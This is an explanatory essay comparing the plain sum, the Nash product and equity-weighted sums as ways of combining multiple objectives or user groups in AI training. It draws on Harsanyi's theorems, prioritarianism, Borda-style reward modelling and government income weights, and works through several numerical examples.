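# Equity weights, the Nash product and the plain sum as aggregators in AI training objectives

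## What an aggregator does, shown on three training plans

An aggregator is a rule that turns several scores into one number. Developers of AI systems need such a rule whenever they train a system for more than one purpose, or on behalf of more than one group of people, because the usual training methods can raise only one number at a time. Welfare economists have used the same kind of rule, which they call a "social welfare function", since the 1930s to judge how well a society's resources are spread over its members. The simplest aggregator adds the scores. Another adds them after giving more weight to whoever has least, and a third multiplies them. Different rules can rank different trained systems as best, so the choice of rule can affect who gains and who loses.

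The need for one number is plainest in reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to shape how language models behave. The model writes an answer, a scoring program or a second model gives that answer a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-reward answers more likely. But a deployed model has to be correct, concise, clear and safe, to use an example from *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026), so each answer gets four scores. Before training can start, someone has to choose a rule for combining them into one number. Engineers call this step scalarization, and they usually do it by weighting the scores and adding them.

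The same problem arises when the scores belong to people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system whose decisions affect more than one person raises the social choice question of how to reconcile people who want different things from it. Standard training on human feedback largely sidesteps this question by pooling everybody's judgements and fitting one model to the pool. Asking each person or group separately gives better information about who wants what, but someone still has to combine the answers.

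### Three groups and three plans

Suppose a company runs an assistant for three equally large groups of users, A, B and C, who might speak different languages. Each group is a component, and the aggregator combines the components' scores. A component's score is called its level, written u_i for component i. Here the level is the number of requests, out of twenty, that the assistant handles well for a typical member of the group. The levels start at 2, 5 and 10.

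Every level has a unit and a zero point. Here, one extra point stands for one more request in twenty handled well, and zero stands for an assistant that handles no request well. Both are easy to set because anyone can count requests. They are much harder to set for satisfaction or welfare.

The company can run only one more round of training and has three plans for it. Plan P improves the assistant for group C, which goes from 10 to 17. Plan Q improves it for group A, which goes from 2 to 4. Plan T raises group A to 8 but makes the assistant slightly worse for B and much worse for C.

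A Pareto improvement makes at least one component better off and none worse off. P and Q are both Pareto improvements on the starting point, but T is not. None of the three plans is a Pareto improvement on another, because in any pair each plan is better for at least one component. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe the Pareto front as the states in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. They divide the planner's work into reaching the front (efficiency) and choosing a place on it (equity). If P, Q and T are the only options, all three are already on the front, so the company only has to choose a place on it.

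In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2020) define a social welfare function as a function of the affected parties' levels that assigns higher values to more desirable distributions. The planner then looks for the highest value that the constraints allow. An aggregator in a training objective is the same kind of function, except that its components need not be people.

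The plain sum, or utilitarian aggregator, adds the levels with equal weights. The Nash product multiplies them. An equity-weighted sum multiplies each level by a weight that is larger the worse off the component is, then adds the results. Economists usually call this an equity weight or a distributional weight. "Inverse-deprivation weight" also works if it is clear that the weight rises with deprivation. The simplest version is one divided by the level. If we compute it once from the starting levels, group A gets a weight of 1/2, group B 1/5 and group C 1/10.

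| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Plain sum | Nash product | Fixed weights 1/2, 1/5, 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Plan P | 2 | 5 | 17 | **24** | 170 | 3.7 |
| Plan Q | 4 | 5 | 10 | 19 | **200** | 4.0 |
| Plan T | 8 | 4 | 5 | 17 | 160 | **5.3** |

Each rule selects a different plan. Under the plain sum, the company carries out P, which helps the group that was already best off and does nothing for the other two. C's seven extra points outweigh the two that A would gain under Q, because the sum counts every point equally, whoever receives it. Under the Nash product, the company carries out Q, which helps the worst-off group without making the others worse off. Q doubles A's level and so doubles the product, while P multiplies it by only 1.7. Under the fixed weights, the company carries out T, which helps A far more than Q does but leaves B and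 C worse off. A's six-point gain counts for half, or 3, while the losses to B and C together count for only 0.7.

Sorted without group names, the three groups' levels are 4, 5 and 10 under plan Q and 4, 5 and 8 under plan T. Any rule that ignores names and counts every gain as an improvement must therefore rank Q above T. The fixed weights instead rank T first because they are attached to particular groups. Group A keeps its weight of 1/2 as it rises from 2 to 8, so it still has the largest weight after becoming the best-off group.

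Updated weights, which the developer recomputes as the levels change, avoid this. They have to be applied to small steps, where a small gain from level u counts in proportion to 1/u. If they were applied to whole plans, every plan would score 3, because a level multiplied by one over itself is always 1. The small gains between two levels add up to the difference between the levels' logarithms. A training run that follows updated 1/u weights is therefore optimizing the Nash product, since adding logarithms ranks plans the same way as multiplying levels. So with the simplest weights, "equity weighting" can favour either T or Q, depending on when the developer computes the weights.

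Some designs use both kinds of priority. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of human judgements when an AI simulator supplies the remaining training labels. The components are simulated individuals, and a component's level is how accurately the labels represent that individual's preferences. The value of collecting a human judgement is roughly the expected gain in accuracy, times a fixed weight for people the application designates as important, times a factor that shrinks as the person's current level rises. The design keeps the weight and the factor separate because some important people may already be well represented, while people who are poorly represented may not be designated as important.

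### One formula for the sum, the product and the lowest level

One family of aggregators holds both the plain sum and the Nash product, along with a rule called maximin that looks only at the lowest level:

W = Σ u_i^(1−ε) / (1−ε), for ε ≥ 0 and ε ≠ 1

W = Σ log u_i, for ε = 1

The parameter ε is the inequality aversion, a name also used in *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022). At ε = 0, the exponent and the denominator are both 1, so W is the plain sum. At ε = 1, the first line would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024), which applies the family to models that learn several tasks together, shows that if 1 is subtracted from each power before dividing, the result approaches log u_i as ε approaches 1. The subtraction lowers every plan's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order.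 For a level of 4 and an ε of 0.99, the expression is 1.396, close to the logarithm of 4, which is 1.386.

When ε is above 1, the powers become reciprocals and W becomes negative, so the best plan is the one whose W is closest to zero. At ε = 2, W is minus the sum of 1/u_i, and the plans score −0.759 (P), −0.550 (Q) and −0.575 (T). As ε grows, the lowest level dominates the total. At ε = 10, a group at level 2 contributes 512 times as much to the total as a group at level 4. In the limit, only the lowest level matters. This rule is called maximin, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. Under maximin, P scores 2, while Q and T tie at 4.

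As ε rises from zero, P ranks first until about 0.825, and Q ranks first at every finite value above that. T never ranks first alone, because every aggregator in the family ignores who gets what. The fixed weights depend on who gets what, so they are not part of the family.

Different fields use different letters for this family, so the literature looks more varied than it is. Chen and Hooker call the parameter α and the family α-fairness. Ding and colleagues use ρ, which equals 1 − ε, so their most inequality-sensitive main setting, ρ = −5, corresponds to ε = 6. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) uses p, also equal to 1 − ε, and takes the p-th root of the average at the end. The root changes the numbers but not the order of the plans, and it turns the Nash product into the geometric mean, the form in which it often appears.

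### Components that are not people

The arithmetic is the same whether the components are groups of users, individuals, or qualities of an answer. Most aggregators in everyday engineering combine qualities of an answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a formatting reward. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added together a reasoning reward, a general reward (for helpfulness or safety, depending on the question) and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but the developers kept it because people found the output more readable. This traded one component of the reward against another, at a rate set by the plain sum.

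A sum can have implicit weights. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a paper on training models to use software tools safely, uses a reward that adds an alignment score between 0 and 3 to a format score between 0 and 2, and subtracts a penalty once a turn exceeds 400 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). The ranges act as weights, because going from worst to best on alignment raises the reward one and a half times as much as going from worst to best on format. Rosenfeld and Xu observe that even plain accuracy is an aggregator. Maximising the share of correct predictions amounts to giving each person a level of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, then maximising the average with equal weights, which are also a choice.

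Verma and colleagues treat requests as components. They use data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers and has only enough staff to telephone some of them each week. A health worker might ask a planning system to prioritise both low-income mothers and older mothers, two groups that only partly overlap. A language model writes twenty candidate reward functions, a separate program scores each candidate on each request, and the user chooses whether to select the winner by the sum, the product or the minimum of its scores.

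Aggregators can also be nested. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant on the geometric mean of the user's welfare and the model's own, each of which is a weighted sum. The user's welfare is half answer quality and half brevity and speed. The model's is 40% quality, 20% brevity and 40% a score for how well it reasoned about the exchange. The product rule therefore favors balance between user and model, but within each weighted sum a gain in brevity can still make up for a loss in quality.

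Plans P, Q and T were designed to make the rules disagree, but the rules often agree on real options. The choice of rule matters little when one candidate is near the top on every component. *MoMHa* (2026), a method for tuning the software that surrounds a language model, scores each candidate by accuracy times safety, divided by the logarithm of the tokens it consumes. Reviewers suspected that the method's lead came from that formula. Its developers re-ranked all 14 variants under five other schemes, including weighted sums. The method stayed first on the synthetic tests under every scheme and no lower than third on the real-world ones.

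### The Nash product and the Nash equilibrium

The Nash product comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Chen and Hooker give its general form as the product of (u_i − d_i), where d_i is what party i gets if bargaining fails. Each factor is therefore a party's gain over its fallback. In the three-plan example, d_i is 0 for every group. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on two-player games, instead measures each player's gain from the lowest payoff that player can get in the game.

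A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. It is stable, but not necessarily good for anyone. In a small example from Zhu and colleagues, a user can ask a vague question or a detailed one, and the assistant can answer straight away or ask something back. The equilibrium in their payoff table is a vague question with a direct answer, worth 1 to each side, while a detailed question with a fuller reply is worth 3 to each. The Nash product is 1 at the equilibrium and 9 at the better outcome, so maximising it would favour the better outcome over the equilibrium. In *GT-HarmBench*, the Nash equilibrium and the outcome with the highest Nash product also differ in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses face.

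The Nash product is most easily confused with "Nash learning from human feedback", a training method that *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced. That method uses the Nash equilibrium instead. The players are two versions of a language model, and the payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one version's response to the other's. The goal of training is to find a version that no rival can beat more than half the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) restates this goal as finding a version that wins on average against any opponent.

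The method can still serve more than one group. Munos and colleagues describe three kinds of people, in nearly equal numbers, whose preferences over three responses form a cycle. Ordinary reward maximisation gives everyone the same response every time, whereas the equilibrium mixes the three responses in roughly equal shares. This mix comes entirely from head-to-head comparisons, although it resembles what a fairness rule would produce. The calculation contains no utility level for any of the three groups, so it has no levels to multiply as a Nash product would.

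## The case for the plain sum

For a utilitarian, one outcome is better than another when it contains more total welfare. For most of the doctrine's history, utilitarians took this adding for granted. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on each person and take the balance, but Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never argued for summing in particular. The economist John Harsanyi did, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He proved that a planner, meaning anyone who ranks options for a group, must add up the members' utilities if the ranking is consistent about risk and respects the members' own preferences. In AI training, the planner is whoever writes the objective.

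### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument is about lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes. A training plan is a lottery because nobody knows exactly how the trained system will behave.

Harsanyi assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries obey expected utility theory, which values a lottery as the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. The theory rests on a few axioms, such as the rule that swapping one prospect for an equally good one inside a larger lottery doesn't make the lottery better or worse. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility scale, which can be set to 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. If a user is indifferent between some outcome and a lottery with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, that outcome has a utility of 0.6.

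The planner's ranking must satisfy the same theory. If everybody finds one lottery at least as good as another, the planner must too, and if somebody also finds it strictly better, the planner must rank it strictly higher. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because people judge the lotteries before they know the outcome. Finally, the planner must be impartial, which means ranking two outcomes equally if they differ only in who has which level of welfare.

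In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) derive a sum from these premises by comparing two coin flips. Suppose an assistant would give one user, Ana, a utility of 0.6 and another, Ben, a utility of 0.3. In the first flip, heads gives both users this assistant and tails gives both their worst outcome. In the second, heads gives Ana her 0.6 and Ben his worst outcome, and tails gives Ana her worst outcome and Ben his 0.3.

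Ana has a 50% chance of 0.6 either way, and Ben has a 50% chance of 0.3 either way. Neither has a reason to care which coin the planner tosses, so the planner must rank the two flips equal. Write V(a, b) for the planner's value when Ana has utility a and Ben has b, and set V(0, 0) at 0. Then

½ V(0.6, 0.3) = ½ V(0.6, 0) + ½ V(0, 0.3)

and the value of the joint outcome splits into a part for Ana and a part for Ben. Ana's part has to be proportional to her utility. She is indifferent between 0.6 for certain and a 60% chance of her best outcome, and Ben is at his worst in both cases, so the planner must be indifferent too. That makes V(0.6, 0) equal to 0.6 × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Ben, and the total is 0.6 times a weight for Ana plus 0.3 times a weight for Ben.

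Impartiality then requires equal weights, once both utilities are on a common scale. Finding that scale is a separate problem. If Ana's weight were larger, the planner would favor her when choosing between two outcomes that differ only in which of them, Ana or Ben, has the higher utility.

The premises exclude the rival aggregators for different reasons. The fixed weights from the three-plan example satisfy expected utility and unanimity, as all positive weights do. They fail only on impartiality, because they are assigned to particular groups. The Nash product is impartial, but it can override a unanimous preference. Suppose every user's utility is the number of requests handled, and the company can either give everyone a level of 4 or take a gamble that leaves everyone at 9 or everyone at 1 with equal probability. The gamble averages 5, so every user prefers it. A planner who adds logarithms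 refuses it, because the certain option gives 1.39 per person and the gamble an expected 1.10. Concern for equality can't explain the refusal, because everyone ends up at the same level in every outcome. Cases like this exist for every degree of inequality aversion above zero.

Unanimity is less compelling when people disagree about the facts. Two groups of users might both favour a risky update because each believes it will be the one to gain, though at most one can be right. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems hold under risk, where the probabilities are given, but fail under uncertainty, where people may hold different ones. The theorem therefore works best if the company supplies the probabilities and takes only preferences from its users.

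Other critics doubt that the planner should obey expected utility, for instance because tossing a coin between two people can seem fairer than choosing one of them. Harsanyi (1978) still called the axioms inescapable for policy decisions.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi first published another argument for the sum in 1953. In it, an observer chooses between societies with an equal chance of becoming anyone in the chosen society. The observer would take on that person's tastes and attitudes as well as their circumstances, so a keen reader's library counts for what it is worth to that reader. A rational observer maximises expected utility, which with equal chances is the average of everyone's utilities. For a fixed number of people, the society with the highest average also has the highest sum.

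If the levels in the three-plan example are utilities, the observer expects 8 from plan P, 6.3 from plan Q and 5.7 from plan T. The observer chooses P, knowing the chance of ending up in group A, which stays at 2, is one in three.

John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to reach maximin. He didn't let the people in it assign probabilities to who they would be, and he argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position. Harsanyi (1975) replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions and neglects the legitimate needs of anyone lucky enough to be well off or in good health. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that decision theory can't settle the disagreement. Rawls designed his set-up to model autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi designed his to model an impersonal point of view, and each reached the principle that suits his ideal.

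The observer also has to compare being one person with being another, and different observers might make that comparison differently. Mongin (2001), in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, found that the argument then yields a different sum for each observer instead of one welfare function for everybody. A company that used this argument to justify its objective would still have to say whose comparisons it relied on.

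Both of Harsanyi's arguments reflect his conviction that a unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) gives the everyday example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. In choosing which friend to give it to, you would surely consider, among other things, who would enjoy it most. A utilitarian applies that test everywhere. If C would gain seven units of welfare from a benefit and A only two, giving it to A produces five fewer units, and C could fairly ask why C's welfare is worth less than A's.

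### How a sum can favour the poor

The plain sum weights everyone's welfare equally, but it can still value a dollar more when it goes to a poorer person, because most people get less out of an extra dollar the more dollars they already have. A common way to model this is to treat welfare as the logarithm of income, so that an extra dollar is worth one divided by the person's income. Someone on $5,000 a year then gains ten times as much from a dollar as someone on $50,000.

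Suppose a planner moves $1,000 from the richer person to the poorer one. The poorer person's welfare rises by log(6,000/5,000), or 0.182, and the richer person's falls by log(50,000/49,000), or 0.020, so the plain sum rises. It would keep rising with further transfers until the two incomes were equal, if moving the money cost nothing and didn't affect how much anyone earned. Harsanyi (1985) accordingly valued economic equality only as a means to more welfare, and favoured moderate redistribution that preserved the incentive to produce.

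If a person's welfare is the logarithm of their income, the plain sum of welfare ranks options exactly as the Nash product of incomes does. So two developers can use the same formula and disagree about what it means. One may think that welfare should be added and that money has diminishing returns, while the other thinks that the product is the fair way to combine people's levels of income, welfare or anything else.

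Plan P has the larger sum of requests handled, but it is the utilitarian choice only if the seventeenth request is worth as much to a user as the third. If welfare is logarithmic in requests, a utilitarian picks plan Q. But if the levels being added already measure welfare, they reflect diminishing returns, and taking logarithms gives extra weight to the worse-off. A utilitarian would say that this counts diminishing returns twice.

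Diminishing returns favour the poor only when people are similar enough in how they turn resources into welfare. If a poor user gets little from an improvement because of a disability or a bad internet connection, maximising the sum can mean giving the improvement to a richer user who gets more from it.

### Equal totals and unequal people

When the levels measure welfare, the plain sum ranks all divisions of the same total equally. Two people with 5 units each count the same as one person with 10 and another with nothing. In the three-plan example, the starting point (2, 5, 10) and plan T (8, 4, 5) both add up to 17, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either.

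Many people find it hard to accept that the plain sum ranks (5, 5) and (10, 0) equally. Utilitarians reply that our intuitions were formed on money, where an equal split usually does produce more welfare, and that envy, humiliation and loss of trust are losses of welfare that should be counted in each person's level. These replies explain why equality usually matters in practice, but they don't answer someone who still prefers (5, 5) to (10, 0) when the numbers already include those losses.

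Rawls made a deeper complaint in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. A painful operation now may be worth having for better health later, because I get the benefit. But when A loses and C gains, nobody has made a worthwhile sacrifice, because C's gain doesn't compensate A.

Harsanyi's defenders point out that his premises are individualist, because the planner's ranking depends only on what is good for each person and not on any separate interests of a state or culture. I think the better reply is that the complaint applies to much more than the plain sum. Under the fixed equity weights, the company carries out plan T, and C gets nothing in return for its losses. The Nash product also lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss. Someone who thinks that no gain to one person can make up for a loss to another has an argument against all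 aggregation, but someone who only wants larger losses to the badly-off to be harder to justify does have a reason to abandon the plain sum.

Robert Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), makes the plain sum look especially bad. The monster gains far more welfare from any resource than everybody else loses by giving it up, so a planner who maximises the sum gives it everything. Diminishing returns don't prevent this, because the monster by definition never has enough. Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we can't really imagine a life millions of times as worthwhile as an ordinary one, so our horror at the example is weak evidence against the plain sum.

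In training, a ceiling on the scores rules out a true utility monster, because group C can gain at most ten more points on a scale that ends at twenty. A milder version is still possible if the developers have far more data for C's language. Each hour of work might then raise C's level by more than A's, and under the plain sum they would keep working on C until it no longer did.

### Do Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare?

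Amartya Sen's objection is the most damaging to the theorem itself. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between lotteries, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they measure how well off people are. Suppose that a person's utility in Harsanyi's sense is the square root of their welfare. The sum of utilities is then 4.47 if two people have 5 units of welfare each, and 3.16 if one has 10 and the other has none. A planner who maximizes this sum satisfies every premise of the theorem and still prefers the equal division. The planner gives a benefit more weight the worse off the person who gets it, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

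According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the theorem ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. A planner should be indifferent between (5, 5) and (10, 0) only if 5 units for certain is exactly as good for a person as a coin flip between 10 and nothing. Bernoulli's hypothesis is the principle that people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare. It would complete Harsanyi's case, but few people would toss a coin to double their welfare or lose it all, and even the philosopher John Broome, who did much to popularise Harsanyi's work, finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight.

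Harsanyi's defenders answer that welfare has no scale other than the one that comes from lotteries. We can often tell that one life is better than another, but Greaves argues that "how much better" never had a precise meaning. She compares it to calling one box twice the size of another, which could refer to side length, face area or volume. If she is right, choosing the lottery scale settles what "twice as well off" means, and Harsanyi hasn't confused two different things. Ng (1999) goes further, arguing that the two kinds of utility are the same apart from the zero point, which makes no difference to a sum over the same people.

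I find Greaves's reply fairly convincing for welfare in general, but it doesn't help a developer who is adding up scores such as the number of requests handled. Those scores have a scale of their own, and users can have any attitude to risk on that scale. Suppose every user is indifferent between an assistant that certainly handles 4 requests and a coin flip between one that handles 2 and one that handles 8, and makes similar choices at other levels. Their utility is then the logarithm of the level, and Harsanyi's premises imply that the company should maximise the sum of the logarithms, which is equivalent to maximising the Nash product of the levels. So the theorem can support either aggregator for the same scores, depending on users' attitude to risk. A company that cites Harsanyi for the plain sum of its scores is assuming that its users are risk-neutral about them.

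### Harsanyi in alignment research

Some alignment researchers now cite Harsanyi when they say what training on human feedback should maximise. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) take the population's average utility as their target and use his theorem to justify it. They also show that standard reward modelling can miss this target badly.

Standard reward modelling starts from pairwise comparisons, in which people see two answers and pick the better one. The developer then fits the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a reward and predicts people's choices from the difference between two rewards. An answer has a 50% chance of being picked if the rewards are equal, and a 73% chance if its reward is one point higher. In fitting the model, the developer pools the choices and treats them as if they all came from the same person.

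Aouad and colleagues give an example with two kinds of users. For 70% of them, a new answer is one unit better than the old one. For the other 30%, it is much worse, say by ten units. The average change in utility is 0.7 minus 3, or −2.3, so a utilitarian keeps the old answer. But the majority picks the new answer 73% of the time, which makes up 51% of all choices, so the fitted reward is higher for the new answer. Making the minority's loss a hundred times larger wouldn't change this, because they already pick the old answer practically every time. More generally, under some assumptions about the data, the fit behaves like a sum with hidden weights that are smallest for the people with the strongest preferences, regardless of how badly off anyone is.

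*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with more than two answers, the fit ranks them by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the average rate at which it beats a random rival. The proof assumes unlimited data and lets each answer have any reward. Under these assumptions, the best fit makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, the rewards rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

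The following example has three possible answers, and users always pick the one that is better for them.

| Answer | Level for 60% of users | Level for 40% of users | Average level | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | **70%** |
| Y | 10 | 4 | **7.6** | 60% |
| Z | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 20% |

The plain sum selects Y, which is six units better than X for most users and two units worse for the rest. Standard reward modelling selects X because everyone prefers X to Z, while 40% of users put Y last. The comparisons don't record how much better or worse Y is for each user. If Y were worth 5 to the majority instead of 10, the plain sum would select X, but the comparisons would be the same.

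The ranking of X and Y also depends on Z. Without Z, Y beats X by 60% to 40% and gets the higher reward, although nobody's level under X or Y has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over answers with deep support from some people, and they mention the old criticism that this rewards blandness. Developers can also change the rule unintentionally. If they replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, as many do, the model ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. In the example, Y then comes first again because it beats each rival by 60% to 40%, but the ranking still uses no information about how much anyone gains.

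Aouad and colleagues propose changing how the reward model learns so that it gets closer to the average. Their sign estimator is trained only to predict which answer in each pair more people will choose, not the size of the majority. They prove that this recovers the order of the average utilities if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In tests on simulated users modelled on real people, without imposing this symmetry, the learned ranking disagreed with the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons, down from 12% with the standard method. But in their 70/30 example the utilities are lopsided, and 51% of the choices still favour the new answer, so the sign estimator would pick it too.

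## The case for weights that rise with deprivation

A planner who follows Harsanyi counts a unit of welfare the same whoever gets it. Many people think it should count for more when it goes to someone badly off, and the simplest way to do this is to weight the terms of the sum. An "inverse-deprivation weight" is inverse to the component's level, not to its deprivation. Dividing one by the deprivation would favor the wrong group. In the three-plan example, group A falls 18 requests short of a perfect twenty and group C falls 10 short, so C would get a weight of 1/10 and A only 1/18.

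### Four ways to set the weight

The table shows four forms of the weight at the starting levels of 2, 5 and 10. The middle column compares how much a small gain counts for each group.

| Form | A : B : C | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One over the level, 1/u_i | 5 : 2 : 1 | The zero point |
| Power of the level, u_i^(−ε), here with ε = 2 | 25 : 4 : 1 | The zero point and ε |
| Rank, here with weights 5, 3 and 1 | 5 : 3 : 1 | How steeply the weights fall with rank |
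| Shortfall below a threshold, here 6 | 4 : 1 : 0 | The threshold, and how fast the weight grows below it |

Setting ε = 1 in the power form gives 1/u_i. The power form is also the slope of the aggregators with inequality aversion ε, since a small gain at level u raises W in proportion to u^(−ε). Under both forms, the weights depend on where zero is set. If users could get one request in twenty done without the assistant, and the company set zero there, the levels would be 1, 4 and 9, and 1/u_i would give A nine times C's weight instead of five times.

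A designer who weights by rank sorts the levels and gives the lowest one the largest weight. The Gini coefficient, the best-known measure of income inequality, implies weights of 5, 3 and 1 for three components. With these weights, P scores 42, Q scores 45 and T scores 43, so Q comes first. With the gentler weights 3, 2 and 1, P comes first. Adding the same amount to every level never changes the order of the plans, so rank weights need no zero point. But the weights don't depend on the size of the gaps between levels. A would have the same weight at 4.9 as it has at 2, as long as B stayed at 5.

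With a threshold, the designer decides what level is enough and counts only shortfalls below it. In the table's version, the company squares each group's shortfall below 6 and minimizes the total. The total starts at 17 and stays there under plan P, because C was already above the threshold. Plans Q and T both reduce it to 5, so they tie even though the best-off group reaches 10 under Q and only 8 under T. That tie is fine if six requests in twenty is enough, but strange if users still care about a seventh.

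### Priority for the worse off

Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture "Equality or Priority?" is the classic statement of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people. Parfit started with an example from Thomas Nagel. A couple has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. If the family moves to the city, the disabled child can get treatment. If it moves to a suburb, the healthy child will flourish. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. The plain sum is therefore higher if the family moves to the suburb, but Nagel thought the disabled child's interest was more urgent.

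Someone who dislikes inequality would also pick the city, but Parfit distinguished the two views. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that blinded everyone who can see would make things better in one respect, although it would help nobody. Parfit called this the levelling down objection. It doesn't apply to prioritarians, because they care about how badly off a person is, not how far that person is behind others. Parfit compared this to people high up a mountain, who struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down.

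A group's weight depends only on its own level under 1/u_i, the power form or a threshold. A rank weight can also change when another group's level changes, so it fits a concern with relative position better than it fits Parfit's view.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler, in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012), defends giving priority to the worse off by appealing to people's claims. Anyone who would be better off under one outcome than another has a claim in favour of the first. The claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they are. Suppose a planner can move one unit of welfare from a person at 10 to a person at 2. Both people have the same amount at stake, so the worse-off person's claim is stronger and the transfer is an improvement, as the Pigou–Dalton principle in economics requires. The plain sum violates this principle because the total is the same before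 and after.

The Pigou–Dalton principle holds whether ε is 0.1 or 10, so a planner needs some further judgement to decide how steep the weights should be.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve (2009) raised a more basic objection. In their example, a person will develop either a mild illness or a severe one, with equal chances, and has to choose a treatment now. One treatment works only on the mild illness and the other only on the severe one, and they offer the same expected gain in welfare. It seems reasonable for the person to be indifferent. A prioritarian choosing on their behalf has to prefer the treatment for the severe illness, because its benefit would come at a lower level of welfare. But if one person is certain to get the mild illness and another the severe one, Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that the severely ill person has the stronger claim. They conclude that priority makes sense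 between people but not within one person's prospects. Adler accepts the awkward result and applies the weights to how lives turn out. Every prioritarian formula conflicts with unanimous preferences in this way, and the same conflict counted against the Nash product in the argument from Harsanyi's theorem.

### A dollar and a unit of welfare

Diminishing returns are another reason to favour the poor, one that utilitarians also accept. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a wealthy one, which is how McKenney explains income weighting in government in *Updating Circular A-4*.

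The two reasons can lead to the same weight. If welfare is the logarithm of income, a dollar does twice as much for someone with half the income of a reference person, so it gets a weight of 2 with no priority involved. If welfare is instead the square root of income, a dollar does 1.41 times as much for the poorer person, whose welfare is 0.71 of the reference person's. If the planner also weights welfare by one over its level, this multiplies the weight by another 1.41, again giving 2.

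Using both reasons is legitimate, as in the square-root case, but the designer can easily count one of them twice. Suppose a company gives two users the same discount, and a wellbeing survey finds that the user on half the reference income gained 2.5 times as much from it. If the company then multiplies that gain by an income weight of 2.5, the poorer user's gain counts about six times as much as the other's. This counts the effect of income twice, because the survey already measured what the money did for each user. A prioritarian might accept the factor of six, but would have to argue for the extra weight as a weight on welfare.

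### Income weights in government

Governments offer the best working precedent for equity weights. In the UK, economists who appraise public spending follow the Treasury's *Green Book*. In its 2022 edition, a recipient's weight was the ratio of a reference income to the recipient's income, raised to the power 1.3. This exponent is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how fast an extra pound loses value as income rises. Someone on half the reference income gets a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.5, and someone on twice the reference income gets about 0.4.

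The figure of 1.3 comes from a study of happiness surveys by Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), so it is an estimate of diminishing returns. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists it alongside 1.0, from the 2003 edition, and 1.5, from a later study, which would make the weight at half the reference income 2.0 and 2.8 respectively. The Treasury assumes 1.0 for discounting, where the same parameter partly determines how much less a benefit is worth to people in a richer future.

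HM Treasury's guidance page, *The Green Book* (2013), has offered the 2026 edition since February and lists the 2022 and earlier editions as withdrawn. *The Green Book 2026* (2026) still counts distributional effects as part of a proposal's social value. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the new edition repeats that distributional analysis is important but adds no major guidance on comparing places, which the Treasury has left to further research and pilots.

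The American precedent was short-lived. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its guide to cost-benefit analysis. The revision let agencies weight each group's gains and losses using the ratio of its income to the national median, with an elasticity of 1.4, so a group at half the median received a weight of about 2.6. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes these weights as a new option for agencies, based on the marginal utility of income. They too were therefore a correction for diminishing returns, which a utilitarian could accept.

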